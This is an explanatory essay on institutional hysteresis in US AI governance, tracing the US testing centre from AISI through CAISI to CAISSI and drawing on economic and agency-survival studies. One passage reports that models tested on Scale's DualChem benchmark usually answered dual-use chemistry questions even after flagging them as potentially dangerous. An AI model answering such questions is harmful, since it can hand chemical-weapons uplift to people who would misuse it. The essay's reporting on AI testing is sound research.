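# Institutional hysteresis after AI governance reversals

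## What does it mean for a governance reversal to leave a residue?

Institutional hysteresis is the tendency of an institution to stay changed after the conditions that changed it have passed. In AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies, agreements and working habits through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence, the idea matters when a government drops a policy and later moves back towards it. Some of what the first policy built may still exist by then, in altered form, and some of what has gone may not come back. The United States went through such a sequence in three years:

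- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which AI companies may volunteer certain advanced models for government testing before release.
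- Autumn 2026: CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Three of these dates come from official texts: the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* covers the first renaming. The second is harder to date exactly. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that in late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the new name appears on 12 October in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. All three names refer to one office, here called the US testing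 centre, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

### Reversal and residue

A governance reversal is a deliberate change of AI policy that withdraws or contradicts the main aims of the previous policy. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 clearly fits this definition. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, which The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes, and Trump then cancelled the order as one item in a list of 78. Neither a programme's decline through neglect nor a change of name alone counts as a reversal.

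A residue is anything an earlier policy built or prompted that still exists after a government withdraws the policy. The policy stance, which is what those in power currently want from AI governance, can change in a day, as it did here, but what the old stance produced does not vanish on the same day. The Trump administration evidently expected to find some residue, because it ordered two reviews that would have had little purpose if revocation had also wiped out what agencies had done. In the revoking order, Trump told two of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. A second order (Federal Register, 2025) set up a separate review of all actions taken under Executive Order 14110.

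Not everything that survives a reversal is residue, though. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In March 2025 Trump informed the Speaker of the House that this emergency remained in effect. It does not count as residue because it would exist even if Biden had never signed anything on AI.

### Hysteresis, slow recovery and a thermostat

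Path dependence means that the present state depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Suppose two agencies want to test AI models, and the companies keep dealing with whichever agency signs an agreement with them first. Even if the agencies are equally competent today, which one does the testing still depends on which signed first.

Hysteresis is the form of path dependence in which restoring the original conditions does not restore the original state. For example, a household thermostat might turn the heating on when the room falls to 18 degrees and off when it reaches 22. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room has warmed up from 18 and off if it has cooled down from 22.

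Suppose the cooling room is at 20 degrees with the heating off, and someone opens a window. When the temperature drops to 17, the heating comes on. After the window is closed, the room warms back to 20, but the heating is still running and will run until the room reaches 22. Restoring the old state requires going past the old condition, not just returning to it.

Slow recovery, or lag, looks much like hysteresis at first, but the original state does return some time after the original conditions do. If someone carries a glass thermometer from a room at 20 degrees into a cold garage and back, it reads low for a few minutes and then reads 20 again, with no remaining trace of the trip.

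The same distinction applies to a government testing team. Suppose one administration closes the team and a later one restores its old mandate, pay and budget. If the team is back at full strength after eighteen months, the recovery was only slow. But the pay that was enough to keep experienced testers may not be enough to bring them back once they have left for a company. If so, this is hysteresis, because the team stays short-handed under the conditions that used to sustain it, and the government would have to offer more than it originally did to rehire them.

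An observer who looks too early cannot tell the two apart. This is a problem in the American case, because less than six months separate the June 2026 order from the accounts of the testing centre published that November. A staff shortage that autumn would be consistent with either.

Both terms also presuppose a return to the old conditions, but in politics those conditions rarely return exactly. In May 2026 CAISI made new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (ABC Color, 2026) suggests that a decisive factor was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had developed but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding critical flaws in software. Nobody had that reason for testing in October 2023.

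Those involved also disagree about whether the June 2026 order was a return at all. In a statement quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*, Senator Mark Warner criticised the administration for having to redo what it had "hastily dismantled". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a continuation of policy that began with the elimination of Biden's policies. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a fundamental shift away from a hands-off approach. A policy made for new reasons can resemble a return even if it owes little to the past. The May agreements look like a mixture, because the motive was probably new but the Biden administration had set up the office that signed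 them.

### Four kinds of residue

Organisations are the easiest residue to see. In 2024 NIST launched an AI Safety Institute Consortium, a forum in which companies, universities and others would advise on measurement. It began with about 200 industry partners and later grew to about 280 members. At the end of May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it a new scope focused on innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that existing members did not have to reapply, but that NIST would ask them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. This is conversion, in which an institution keeps its structure while those in charge turn it to new purposes.

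People and skills are a separate residue, because they can leave while the organisation stays. CNA, relaying a report in The Information, described a plan in October 2026 to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House. Their knowledge of how to test a model would go with them. It would still be available to the government, but no longer in the place where other testers could learn from it. (The report did not name the three, so it is unclear whether any of them had served since the Biden years.)

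Rules and habits survive less visibly. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to safety evaluations with AISI, though no law required them to. In the summer of 2026, well over a year after the revocation, the centre was working with both companies and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its scientists were examining unreleased models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. The practice of voluntarily giving government testers access to models before release has lasted, although the list of companies has changed and their reasons may have too.

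The last kind consists of rules that other jurisdictions have adopted. If a state legislature copies a federal definition into its own statute, the copy remains in force when a president revokes the original. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal AI bill in November 2026 so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. This is evidence that state AI laws constrain what Washington can do, but it doesn't show that any particular law descends from Executive Order 14110. Some states may have legislated because the federal government had withdrawn, which would make their laws a product of the reversal.

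### Help, hindrance and surviving names

A residue can make it easier to return to the earlier policy. An administration that wants to resume testing can begin at once if it finds an office, a set of contacts and a standard form of agreement already in place. A residue can also make a return harder, and so can what the reversal itself leaves behind. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an aim that dates from the 2025 renaming. A future president who wanted to coordinate rules with Europe would inherit a testing centre whose staff have been told to do roughly the opposite. The centre's existence may also make legislators feel less pressure to fund testing, because they can believe that somebody is already doing it.

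For that reason the survival of a body, or of its name, proves little. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that CAISSI had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Sixteen days after the story, it did publish a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("uplift" is the field's word for how much a system adds to what its user could do unaided). But that draft was about method, and members of Congress had begun asking in August about the disappearance of reports on how particular models performed.

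A new name is also weak evidence that an institution's work has changed. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, the department said that existing programmes, open solicitations and partnerships would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Shortly before AISI was renamed in 2025, officials were considering a name that kept the word "safety", and the draft announcement described in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) gave the institute largely the same responsibilities.

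Evaluation capacity is a better indicator of residue than an institution's name. It consists of the people, methods, model access and computing resources that let a government test advanced AI models. It is harder to observe than a name, and parts of it are confidential.

### Scenarios, and what a governance axis leaves out

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners write several contrasting, internally consistent accounts of how the coming years might go, and ask how a given plan would fare in each. These accounts, called scenarios, are not predictions. To keep the scenarios distinct, planners often choose one or two large uncertainties and turn each into a scenario axis, a line with opposite outcomes at its ends. For example, crossing an axis from slow to fast AI progress with an axis from weak to strong governance produces four combinations,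 each the basis for one scenario.

Writers tend to leave history out of the governance axis. When they mark a world as "strong governance" in 2029, they have usually recorded what the government wants that year, not what it can do, which depends on the years before.

Two such worlds could have different histories. In one, the government has tested models continuously since 2023. In the other, it closed its testing team in 2025, and a new president ordered testing to resume last month. Both governments want the same thing, so both sit at the same point on the axis. Then a company reports that a model it is about to release may be able to help design a pathogen. The first government has experienced testers, a method it has used before and a working arrangement for access to the model. The second is still recruiting testers. Two worlds at the "weak" end can differ in the same way, since a hands-off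 government that has kept a small testing office can act within weeks of changing its mind.

A memoryless scenario is one in which governance at any date depends only on the policy stance at that date. In symbols, with G for what governance achieves and S for the policy stance, it assumes

G(t) = f(S(t)).

The thermostat breaks a formula of this type, because 20 degrees goes with both "on" and "off". The remedy is to add a second quantity that carries over from one period to the next, here evaluation capacity C:

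G(t) = f(S(t), C(t)).

Leaving C out is sometimes reasonable. If a government can rebuild its capacity in a year and each step of the scenario covers ten years, the delay fits within one step and the simpler formula loses nothing. But AI scenarios tend to use much shorter steps, and developers can release several generations of models in the time it takes to rebuild a team.

Anyone writing American scenarios now faces this question. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report a strong desire for oversight of AI companies but no settled plan. A writer who responds by moving the governance marker to "strong" for 2027 still has to decide how much a testing centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head could do with the new mandate.

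## Why does undoing a decision not undo its effects?

Adding evaluation capacity to the formula lets a scenario depend on its history, but it does not explain why capacity would not fall and recover with the policy stance. Five mechanisms can keep capacity from following policy. Some produce true hysteresis, while others only delay the return to the old state.

### Sunk costs and two thresholds

The clearest account comes from economics. A sunk cost is one that nobody can recover after paying it, such as the cost of recruiting a team or developing a test. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that pays once to enter a market and once to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm does best by following two trigger prices. The entry trigger is higher than its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, and the exit trigger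 is lower than its running costs minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the two, the firm stays where it is, whether in the market or out of it. Dixit found that this hysteresis is significant even when the sunk costs are small.

A government office is a simpler example, ignoring interest and uncertainty. Suppose an office costs 30 to set up and 10 a year to run, over five years. Creating and running it costs 30 + 5 × 10 = 80 in total, or 16 a year, so it is worth creating only if those in power value its work at more than 16 a year. Once the office exists, the 30 can't be recovered. Closing it saves only the 10 a year, so it is worth closing only if they come to value its work at less than 10 a year.

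If the office's work is worth 13 a year, whether a government has an office depends on whether it already had one. Over five years the work is worth 65. A government without an office would have to spend 80 to set one up and run it for that time, a loss of 15, while a government that already has one would spend 50, a gain of 15.

A governance reversal can move the value of the office's work across both thresholds. Suppose one government values the work at 18 and creates the office, the next values it at 8 and closes it, and a third values it at 13. The third government would have kept an existing office open, but it will not set up a new one. This is hysteresis, because the office stays closed until a government values the work above 16.

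The size of the gap depends on how much of the set-up cost is lost at closure. If the old office left behind a written method and a standard agreement with companies, restarting it might cost 5 instead of 30. The threshold for reopening would then be 10 + 5/5 = 11, so the third government would reopen the office and the closure would have caused only a short delay.

Uncertainty widens the gap. Suppose the open office is worth 8 this year, and for the four years after that it will be worth either 14 or 4 a year, with equal odds. The average of 9 is still below the running cost, but a government does better by waiting a year than by closing the office now. It loses 2 that year and then learns which case it is in. If the value is 14, it keeps the office and gains 4 × 4 = 16. If the value is 4, it closes the office and loses nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth −2 + 16/2 = 6 on average. A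 government that had already closed the office would not benefit from reopening it even if the value turned out to be 14, because a gain of 16 would not cover a new set-up cost of 30.

The same reasoning delays creation. Suppose an office would be worth 17 this year and then either 24 or 10 a year for four years. Creating it now has an expected gain of 5, but waiting a year and creating it only if the value is 24 has an expected gain of 13. So a government may wait even though 17 is above the simple threshold of 16. Real firms appear to act this way. Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that they wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before investing, and stay in business for long periods at a loss.

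In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) treated abolishing a federal agency as costly and irreversible, because they considered it virtually impossible to recreate the same agency afterwards. They therefore predicted that politicians would watch a new agency for a while before ending it, and would be less willing to end one when money was short, since closure costs money up front. Data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 fitted both predictions. The risk of abolition was highest about five years after an agency began work, and it was lower when the deficit was high.

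One reason not to lean too hard on the analogy is that research can behave differently from ordinary production. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a firm whose research has unpredictable outcomes and found that it may abandon a project early, sometimes while it still expects a profit. In the office example, that would mean closing at a value of 11 or 12 instead of below 10. Some of a testing centre's work is research of this type.

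In Dixit's model, the same firm decides whether to close and whether to reopen. But a president who closes an office rarely pays to reopen it, so they have less reason to keep that option open. A president who wants the closure to last may even see the cost of reopening as an advantage.

### Increasing returns

Sunk costs arise once, at the start, but under increasing returns the benefit of staying with a choice keeps growing as more people make it or as they go on using it. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the idea for competing technologies, and the political scientist Paul Pierson applied it to politics. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) summarises Pierson as arguing that each round of repetition makes staying easier and leaving harder, until only a disproportionate push from outside can reverse the original choice.

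Suppose ten AI companies use the same format, A, for their safety reports because an earlier government required it. Each company gains one unit of benefit for every other company that uses its format, since reviewers and contractors all know how to read it. A rival format, B, is better and gives any company that uses it four extra units, regardless of what the others use. When the requirement lapses, a company that stays with A gets nine units, while a company that moves to B alone gets four. No company moves, so all ten keep using A even though the law no longer requires it.

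A new government pays each company 6 to use B. The first to move gets 4 + 6 = 10, which beats 9. Each departure makes A less attractive, and soon all ten have moved. If the payments then stop, B is still worth 9 + 4 = 13 to each of them, while a company that went back alone to A would get nothing. The conditions are the same as before the payments began, but the companies are on a different format. This is hysteresis, and it can work for or against the earlier policy, depending on which side last succeeded in moving the companies.

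Increasing returns do not always lock companies in, though. If B were better by 12, companies would leave A without any payment, perhaps as their contracts came up for renewal. A would linger for a year or two, and an observer might mistake this slow adjustment for lock-in. Lock-in also takes time to develop, and Biden's order stood for about fifteen months, which gave companies and agencies little chance to build habits around it that were hard to abandon.

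### Conversion and layering

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen have studied how institutions change gradually without anyone abolishing them. One way is conversion, in which those in charge give an existing body new purposes, as happened with the US testing centre. Another is layering, in which they add new rules or bodies without removing the old ones.

On its own, conversion only slows recovery. If a minister changed an office's purpose with a memo, a later minister can change it back with another, and the staff will need some months to adjust. Conversion leads to hysteresis only when it comes with other changes that a second memo can't undo. For example, the specialists may resign because they dislike the new work, or the office may gain new clients who would object to losing it.

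Layering, which adds new duties to an institution without removing the old ones, is harder to reverse. Suppose a government sets up an office to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and its successor keeps that duty but adds another, promoting exports of the same models. A third government that shares the first one's aims can make testing the priority again, but the export duty, the people hired for it and the exporters who rely on it remain. The third government has to remove the added duty deliberately, and it may decide that doing so isn't worth a political fight. The office would then keep two conflicting purposes under a government that would never have combined them.

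Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applied this literature to AI governance before most of the institutions in question existed. She argued that new AI institutions would be difficult to change once established and would constrain or speed up later policy. She also cited a suggestion by scholars of international organisations that adding an institution can be easier than changing or dismantling one that works badly. If that holds for AI bodies, each policy reversal will tend to add new institutions while leaving old ones in place. Stix based these claims on earlier work on other institutions and did not test them on AI bodies.

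### Beneficiaries

Also, once an office exists, its staff, the companies that use its certificates and the researchers who rely on its data want it to continue. Carpenter and Lewis trace this idea to Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who argued in 1950 that agencies survive by finding support among legislators, clients and other interested groups. A government that wants to close an agency may have to pay for severance and relocation, compensate the people the agency served, and offer other spending to politicians whose votes it needs.

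This produces hysteresis when the supporters owe their strength to the office. Before the office exists, no company has a certificate to defend. Once twenty companies use the certificate to sell abroad, a government that would never have created the office may decide that closing it is not worth the trouble. After a closure, the companies find another certificate and stop lobbying, so a later government that wants the office back finds few allies. Companies that saved money when reporting duties lapsed also now lobby against restoring them. If the supporters can win only two more years of funding, however, they delay the closure but do not produce hysteresis.

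The Republican majority that took over Congress in 1995 listed three science agencies in the Interior Department for abolition. According to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002), Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, which survived intact. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that the Bureau of Mines was gone within three months and that more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. All three agencies faced the same hostile majority, so hostility alone cannot explain their different outcomes. Neither study shows how much of the difference came from the agencies' supporters.

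### One signature, many actions

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one. The new order ends the old one's instructions but does not automatically undo what agencies did while following them. A finished regulation normally stays in force until the agency repeals it, usually after notice and public comment. A signed agreement runs until it expires or a party ends it. Someone has to find each of these actions and decide what to do about it, which is why Trump's revocation in January 2025 came with an instruction to review them.

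This legal asymmetry mostly slows recovery. Reviewers who work through the whole list will eventually undo everything they can, although this takes longer than revoking the policy did. But the reversal may not last long enough for them to finish, and some actions can't be undone. For example, companies that have learned a published testing method will still know it after the agency withdraws it from its website.

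The asymmetry also affects any later attempt to restore the original policy. A new president could reissue the text of Executive Order 14110 in a day. But agencies would have to repeat the full rulemaking procedure for any rule they had repealed in the meantime, and companies would have to agree again to anything that had been voluntary.

### How often do American agencies die?

If these mechanisms are strong, one might expect government bodies to be very hard to abolish, as political scientists long believed they were. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) was an early attempt to check. According to Boin and colleagues, it found that only 15% of the federal organisations that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis reports the same result as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or about 6%. The two figures are consistent if about 180 of the 421 agencies existed in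 1923 and the rest were founded later, since 27 is 15% of 180.

In Lewis's own count, by contrast, 251 of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure that appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Kaufman and Lewis disagree mainly because they studied different sets of agencies. Kaufman compared two dates fifty years apart, so he missed short-lived agencies, such as any founded in 1933 and abolished in 1943. He also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be sturdier than independent ones, and he admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis followed every agency from its creation, except advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual.

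Whether an agency counts as terminated also depends on the definition used. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed while its staff and some of its work carried on. A change of name alone did not count. By that rule, AISI survived its renaming in June 2025 because it stayed within NIST. *Organizational Demography*, however, describes a political-control perspective in which even a new name is a significant act of control over a public body, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency in 1998.

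Lewis's results support the idea that reversals endanger agencies. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Agencies created while one party controlled both Congress and the White House were about 20% less likely to survive ten years if the other party later controlled both.

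Government agencies do not always last, however. Boin and colleagues followed 63 New Deal organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term in the 1930s and found that 16 still existed in 2007. Of the rest, 83% ended under a Democratic president and Congress. Roosevelt's own party abolished them, often because the emergency that had prompted them was over. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, abolished none of them.

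The closest evidence on legal asymmetry is also mixed. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, whereas Kaufman had found no difference. The New Deal organisations created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 8.5 years for those created by executive or departmental order. But only eight were created by order, and the effect was not statistically significant once Boin and colleagues controlled for other features of the organisations.

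High death rates among agencies do not count against hysteresis, because politicians often end an agency and keep its functions. Congress did this when it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Death rates also do not show whether an abolished agency comes back when its supporters return to power, which is the test for hysteresis. Neither Lewis nor Boin and colleagues recorded how often a later government revived an agency, only when agencies ended.

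### Does path dependence explain too much?

A sceptic could object that "path dependence" can explain any outcome after the fact, and so gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. If a testing office survives a reversal, the explanation is that its defenders were strong or its costs were sunk. If it closes, the reversal was a turning point that set a new path. If it survives in altered form, the change is called conversion.

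A claim that past decisions have lasting effects can be tested if it names its mechanism beforehand and specifies what would show that the mechanism was absent. Many looser claims can't be tested in this way. The economist Anthony Downs held that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because its ties to its clients grow stronger. This implies that the risk of abolition is highest at the beginning and then falls. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk rose for several years before it fell. An agency's history still affected its chances of survival, but not in the way Downs had proposed.

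For a reversal in AI policy, the predictions might look like this:

| Mechanism | What to expect | What would show it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk set-up costs | A closed office stays closed at a level of political support that used to keep it open | The government reopens it as soon as support is back at that level |
| Increasing returns | Companies keep a shared method after the pressure to use it ends | Companies drop the method one by one, with no outside push |
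| Conversion | The old purpose comes back some months after new instructions | The new purpose persists even though staff and clients have not changed |
| Layering | Duties added during the reversal remain after the policy stance returns | The returning government removes them as easily as its predecessor added them |
| Beneficiaries | Offices with organised users survive more often than similar offices without them | Both types of office survive equally often |
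| Legal asymmetry | Orders end at once, while regulations and agreements end later | Agencies' completed actions lapse together with the order |

A government may keep an office after a reversal simply because it wants one, so even a correct prediction that the office will survive needs a comparison. The best evidence would come from two places that have the same policy today but had different policies in the past.

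### A ratchet in welfare administration

Dedyaev comes closer to this standard than most writers on the subject. He studied six systems that American states and counties use in welfare administration, and asked whether each worked mainly to support recipients or to control them. His main indicator was who bears the consequences of the system's mistakes. He proposed an "institutional ratchet", in which systems drift towards control under ordinary budget pressure but move back only under disproportionate outside force, such as a court ruling. He said his claim about reversal would fail if officials had undone a shift to control through ordinary management, with about as much effort as the original shift took.

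The evidence for that claim is thin. It rests on MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits and that falsely accused about 40,000 people. Dedyaev says that a single administrative decision switched it on, while switching it off took nine years of litigation and a $20 million settlement. He also says this is the only one of the six cases in which everything a reversal required is visible. He coded all the cases alone, so nobody has independently checked his judgements.

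The dates are a bigger problem. Dedyaev's own table places the automated fraud findings in 2013–2015. The earliest outside intervention he lists is a settlement in 2017, followed by a state Supreme Court decision in 2022 and the compensation in 2024. The automated findings had apparently stopped before any of these, so the nine years seem to measure how long the victims waited for redress, not how long it took to stop the machine. (He also writes that MiDAS emerged from the pandemic crisis, which cannot be right for a system launched in 2013.)

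The costs Dedyaev assigns to adopting and reversing MiDAS are also not comparable. For adoption, he counts the decision to activate the system but not the expense of building it. For reversal, he includes compensation for harm, which the state would have owed even if it could have restored the old procedure overnight.

The other five cases do not show how hard a reversal is either. A critical audit left New York's fraud-detection system unchanged, and nine years of outside scrutiny did not shift a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These cases show that such systems can be stable under pressure, but nobody reversed them. In Washington State, the legislature easily strengthened a support programme twice through ordinary legislation, but those changes did not undo a shift to control.

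The evidence supports only a narrower finding about one system. After the court cases and new legislation, Michigan ended up with a new legal limit on what the system could do instead of returning to its earlier arrangement. This lasting change is consistent with hysteresis, but it does not establish that reversals generally need outside force. Dedyaev acknowledges that his documents are richest where a change led to open conflict and may miss quieter changes. A reversal that officials made easily and without a fight would refute his claim, but his method is most likely to overlook such cases.

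## What remained of the government safety institutes after they were renamed?

The US testing centre went through a reversal, two name changes and a partial return to pre-release testing in less than three years, which makes it a good case for studying the mechanisms described above. Britain offers a rough comparison because it renamed its institute in February 2025 without a change of government.

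### One office at four dates

The Biden administration created AISI in November 2023, the month after Executive Order 14110, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Congress never passed a law establishing it. When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost its policy basis but remained part of NIST, and its future depended on the Commerce Secretary. Axios reported that in early 2025 it narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

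| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AISI | CAISI | CAISI | CAISSI |
| Stated mission | Assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks, bring interested parties together | Serve as industry's main contact for testing, assess national security risks and foreign models, resist foreign regulation | As in late 2025 | Almost the same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Legal basis | Executive action | Commerce Secretary's decision | Commerce Secretary's decision | Unchanged, with a bill pending |
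| Budget | $10 million a year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Model access | Tests of unreleased models | Work with American developers, tests of DeepSeek's public models | Testing agreements with more developers | Unreleased models, as of the summer |
| Company agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, and Scale AI for research | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | Work with all five developers, as of the summer |
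| Reporting line | NIST, within Commerce | NIST, within Commerce | The same, with two White House officials invited to co-manage | Formally the same, with informal reporting to the White House |

The centre's budget was small before the reversal, and the Trump administration left it unchanged. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, the number of developers working with the centre rose from two to five.

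The mission changed most in June 2025. Nextgov reports that AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had spoken in March 2024 of reducing the risks of AI models and of watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the testing and the voluntary agreements but focused them on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also added duties, including assessing adversaries' AI systems, so the change involved layering as well as conversion.

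The mission hardly changed in autumn 2026. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reproduced part of the June 2025 text, including the first task on its list. NIST's current version of that task replaces "AI" with "SI" and omits a reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, but is otherwise the same in substance.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

Trump's order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" tells agencies to write "super intelligence". It dates from 29 September 2026, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, which describes how NASA hurried to comply. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. The order, as quoted by Business Today, gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence,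 so a system does not have to be any more capable to qualify.

NIST moved quickly. Its old topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September. The press had reported the centre's new name by 12 October, and NIST was publishing under it four days later.

The order explains why the centre dropped "AI" from its name, but not the wording of the new one. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The centre instead became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts "Innovation" before "Standards". No separate act renaming the centre is known. Commerce most likely changed the name while carrying out the order, between 29 September and 12 October.

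The change probably had little legal effect. ExecutiveGov reports that the order does not require agencies to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. Companies that signed agreements with AISI or CAISI should therefore not have to sign them again just because the office has a new name.

### The companies' agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with AISI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki. Within months, the American and British governments ran their first joint test, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's list of the centre's work includes two joint pre-deployment evaluations from the last months of Biden's term. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not end the agreements, because the companies had made them with the institute.

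CAISI reached the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, nearly a year after its first renaming. The details later disappeared from the website. In mid-November, NIST's AI news list still included CAISI's April evaluation of a DeepSeek model and its research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, but had no entry for the three companies.

The centre was still working with all five developers that summer, so the missing details do not show that the agreements had lapsed. But they make it harder for outsiders to judge how useful the agreements are. "Access" in the table above could mean that a company handed over a model two months before release or two days before, and that it let testers switch off the safeguards or only use the model as a customer would.

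The agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, took longer to produce anything public. The two sides announced it in February 2025, the month after the revocation, as a formal contract for joint research. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the idea came from Scale's contacts with AISI when the institute was new. The first benchmark, or standardised test, appeared in October 2026, about twenty months after the announcement, and by then the office had changed its name twice.

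The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The government chose chemistry as the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The researchers did not find the pattern they had expected, in which refusals become more common as the risk rises and the benefit falls.

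DualChem shows that a research project can survive changes in the office that commissions it. But it is only partly left over from Biden's policy, because the agreement was made after the reversal. The results also come from Scale, whose policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests for any other subject the government wanted. Scale therefore has a commercial interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

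### The taskforce, the consortium and the international network

AISI also led a group of federal agencies that test AI models for national security risks. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce began on 20 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

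- the National Institutes of Health
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)

The members agreed to develop test methods and assess risks together, and to run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a note added to the announcement by May 2026, NIST reports that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies. The size of the increase depends on how one counts members. The original announcement's summary names six departments and agencies, but the taskforce had more than ten members from the start if each national laboratory counts separately.

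TRAINS probably survived January 2025 partly because Biden's officials had based it on a separate national security memorandum, not directly on Executive Order 14110. Its members also had their own reasons to keep it, since a laboratory with expertise in nuclear materials may have no staff who can test a chatbot. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a new national security memorandum in June 2026 to replace a Biden-era directive. If that directive was the one behind TRAINS, the taskforce may have lost that basis, and NIST's note from May is too early to show whether it survived.

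NIST's consortium of companies and universities was also still active in autumn 2026, after losing "safety" from its name that May. Members of its Task Group 8, which works on the monitoring and containment of AI agents, commented on new federal guidance that October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. (NIST had announced only six task groups in May. It may have added more since, or the numbers may not run from one to six.)

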